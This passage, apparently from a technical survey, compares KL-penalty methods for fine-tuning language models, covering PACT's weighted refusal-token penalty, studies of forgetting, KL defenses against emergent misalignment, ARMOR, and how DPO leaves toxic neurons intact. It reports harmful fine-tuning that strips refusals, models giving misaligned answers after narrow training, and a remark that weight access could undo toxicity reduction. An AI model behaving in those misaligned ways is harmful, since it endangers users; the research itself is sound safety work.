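The PACT loss adds a penalty on these tokens to the SFT loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PACT}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\lambda}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(\tilde\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)$$

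Here $T$ is the length of the response, λ is 3, and the tildes mean that each distribution covers only the 50 tokens. In the reference distribution, each token also has a weight equal to its average increase from safety training.

Because of these weights, PACT does more than preserve the reference model's behaviour. Suppose that two safety tokens are equally likely under the reference model, but one has three times the weight of the other. Their target probabilities are then 75% and 25%, so even a model identical to the reference is penalised, which pushes it towards the token with the larger weight, the one more typical of refusals. On Llama-3.1-8B, PACT reduced HarmBench attack success from 9.5% before any fine-tuning to 0%, which staying close to the reference model could not have achieved.

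The PACT team added the parts of the penalty one at a time, on the news task with 10% harmful data:

| Penalty | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| KL over the whole vocabulary | 89.3% | 73.0% |
| KL over the 50 tokens only | 88.5% | 69.0% |
| With token weights | 89.2% | 51.5% |
| With a reference that partly ignores the prompt | 88.7% | 10.5% |
| With less of that reference later in the response | 89.1% | 13.5% |

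Restricting the KL penalty to a few tokens helped by only four points. The largest improvement came from changing the reference model's input. When a training example is harmful, an ordinary penalty keeps the fine-tuned model close to the reference model's predictions for the next token, given the harmful request and the answer so far. The tests with the first five tokens showed that a safety-trained model often continues such an answer, so imitating it there preserves very little of its safe behaviour.

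PACT therefore runs the reference model a second time with the request removed and mixes the two predictions. A formula raises the share of the second prediction when the model in training seems less certain how to refuse. At the start of a response, this share stays between 27% and 73%, even for harmless examples, because the formula applies σ to a number between −1 and 1.

On the same task, constrained SFT had an attack success rate of 45.5%, compared with 73% for the KL penalty over the whole vocabulary. A plausible reason is that constrained SFT gives the opening tokens extra protection.

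### Does distance predict forgetting?

A KL penalty makes sense only if models that move further from the reference lose more of their earlier abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested this by fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, with either SFT or reinforcement learning, and then evaluating it on unrelated benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning had forgotten much less than the SFT models, although their training had no KL penalty.

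To find out why, the researchers needed an experiment small enough to repeat many times. They trained a small network to recognise pictures of clothes and to tell even digits from odd ones, then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how well it still recognised clothes. When the picture showed an even digit, any even digit counted as a correct answer, so the network could get the task right in many ways.

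For example, suppose the network is given a 4 and assigns half its probability to even digits, with only 0.1% on "0". If we double the probability of every even digit and set the odd ones to zero, the network is always right and its reverse KL from the original is log 2, or 0.69. If we train it to answer "0" every time, it is also always right, but the reverse KL is 6.9.

The forward KL from the original network, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Reverse KL explained 93%, and measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%. In the language models, forward KL explained 71%.

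Shenfeld and colleagues also trained the small network on the correct labels closest to its original predictions. This supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore came from training on correct answers that the model already gives, whereas a fixed dataset may contain very different ones.

Applying this result to refusals is an extrapolation, because the tests of forgetting covered knowledge, common sense, coding, truthfulness and following instructions, but not harmful requests. The link between KL and forgetting may be weaker for refusals, since changing a few opening tokens can remove them. The researchers also have no explanation of why a larger KL on one task should disrupt others.

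Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, did include refusals. They trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters, and their tests for forgetting included two safety datasets. SFT again caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning, though their main comparison averages the safety scores with the others.

Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference to the balance between learning and forgetting, except for Llama models trained to follow instructions. The source of the training responses mattered much more. SFT on correct responses generated by the original model still caused substantial forgetting, but forgetting fell considerably when the model generated fresh responses at the start of each pass through the data.

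The two papers are compatible. A model that learns from its own recent responses can stay close to its reference without a penalty, so adding one has little effect. When the examples come from elsewhere, the penalty has to counteract what the model learns from them. This may be why adding a penalty to SFT preserved so little of the model's ability to follow instructions in the Proximal SFT experiments. Learning from the model's own responses requires a way to tell which are correct, and a customer who supplies only examples may not have one.

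### KL penalties and emergent misalignment

Besides weakening refusals, fine-tuning can cause *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, begins to give harmful answers to unrelated everyday questions. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding a KL penalty to SFT, computed on the same training data and given a weight of 0.1 (*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, 2025).

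The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave misaligned answers. "Own subject" means new questions on the subject of the training data.

| Training data | Everyday questions, SFT | Everyday questions, with KL | Own subject, SFT | Own subject, with KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Bad legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Bad medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
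| Bad security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The penalty cut misalignment on everyday questions by 90% to 92%, although none of those questions were in the data used to compute the penalty. It also reduced how much the model learned from its training data by 31% to 62%. This is a problem for a provider's customers who need their models to learn unusual things, even if it may seem desirable when the data are harmful. Kaczér and colleagues tested this with arithmetic problems in which the symbols had swapped meanings, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Models trained with SFT solved 30% to 38% of these problems, and those trained with SFT and the penalty solved 0% to 1%.

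A weight of 0.1 should not have that effect by itself. If the penalty is a forward KL averaged over tokens, the best policy still gives the example's token a probability of at least 91%. The published formula doesn't specify the direction of the KL or whether it is summed or averaged over tokens. Summing would make the effective weight much larger. The failure was also specific to the swapped symbols. On questions in Faroese, a language the original model could barely handle, the penalty raised the score from 41.6% to 44.6%.

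Computing the KL penalty on subjects outside the customer's data restricts how far the trained behaviour spreads. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* reports that KL penalties designed to preserve behaviour in other domains produced models that gave bad medical advice but answered general questions normally. A penalty computed on the customer's own data instead restricts what the customer can teach the model.

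The protection may not last once the penalty is removed. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* finds that general misalignment is a more stable and efficient way to fit the data than misalignment on one subject. According to Kaczér and colleagues, later work by Soligo and colleagues shows that a little further training without the penalty is enough for the misalignment to spread.

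Kaczér and colleagues got their best overall results by adding 5% more data from a general set of instructions and answers, choosing examples that an aligned model found much more likely than misaligned models did. Misalignment on everyday questions fell to between 0.3% and 1.5%, and the model learned its training data as well as before. However, 11% to 15% of its answers were incoherent, compared with 1% to 2% for the KL penalty.

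Measurements of emergent misalignment are fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to reverse misalignment almost at once, but largely because of response length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the same answers score quite differently under different judges and thresholds. Kaczér and colleagues repeated part of their judging with a stronger model and got the same ranking of methods, but most of their figures come from single runs. A fall in misalignment of about 90% on all four datasets is probably real, but one-point differences between good methods may not be.

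### When a penalty only delays the damage

Reinforcement learning can also damage a model if it goes on long enough. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. The reward kept rising, but accuracy on new competition problems eventually began to fall. The researchers went back to the best checkpoint, made it the reference model and continued training with a reverse-KL penalty.

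With β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, accuracy still collapsed, but later. With β at 1, it neither collapsed nor improved. Raising β reduced the reverse KL sharply and the forward KL much more slowly. The model still wrote things that the reference might have written, but it had stopped using many of the reference's other solutions, which is the weakness of reverse KL described at the start.

Their remedy, ARMOR, adds one correct solution written by the reference model to each group of responses the model trains on. This alone stopped the collapse. ARMOR also trains a mixture of the current model and the reference, which raised accuracy further, but the mixture eventually collapsed without the added solutions. With both parts, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 37.1% to 43.0%, and scores on two tests of general knowledge rose by 4.2 and 2.1 points. The researchers chose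 their checkpoints by AIME accuracy, which inflates the AIME result. With another training algorithm, the general-knowledge scores fell by 1 to 2 points.

ARMOR concerns reasoning, so it can't show that the same remedy would preserve refusals. Like Kaczér and colleagues' method of mixing in extra examples, it preserves a behaviour by continuing to train the model on examples of that behaviour. Training on the reference model's own responses also reduces the forward KL. ARMOR keeps only the correct responses, so the model retains the reference's useful behaviour without being trained to repeat its mistakes.

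### What DPO leaves in place

A method that keeps a model close to its reference may also keep abilities that developers wanted to remove. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) examines GPT-2 medium before and after DPO trained it to avoid toxic language. Some of the model's neurons raise the probability of insults and obscenities when active. The researchers found them by comparing each neuron's output with a direction that separates toxic from harmless comments.

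DPO reduced the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, yet it left the neurons that promote toxic text almost unchanged. Small changes elsewhere in the network shifted its internal state so that those neurons activated less. When Lee and colleagues made seven of them easier to activate, toxicity returned to 0.458 and fluency stayed the same.

They suggest that DPO's link to the reference model spread small changes across the network. This is a hypothesis, and a low learning rate could have the same effect. The experiments on forgetting also showed that small weight changes are poor evidence that behaviour has stayed the same, and here such changes were enough to halve the toxicity.

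Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) corrected part of this account in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, which Lee co-authored. They took four models before DPO and set the activity of the 256 most toxic neurons to its level after DPO. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, 17% in Mistral-7B and only about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Most of the reduction in toxicity came from slight shifts across all the neurons, about half of which moved towards toxicity. Copying only the shifts away from toxicity reduced it more than DPO did in two models and nearly as much in the other two.

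So DPO does not work mainly by quieting a few toxic neurons, but the later experiments still support the view that it leaves them largely intact. They also show that the change is simple. Yang and colleagues reduced toxicity as much as DPO or more in all four models by adjusting the neurons' activity along the toxicity direction, without any training, although the text matched the original Wikipedia passages slightly less well. Someone with access to a model's weights could presumably make the opposite adjustment.
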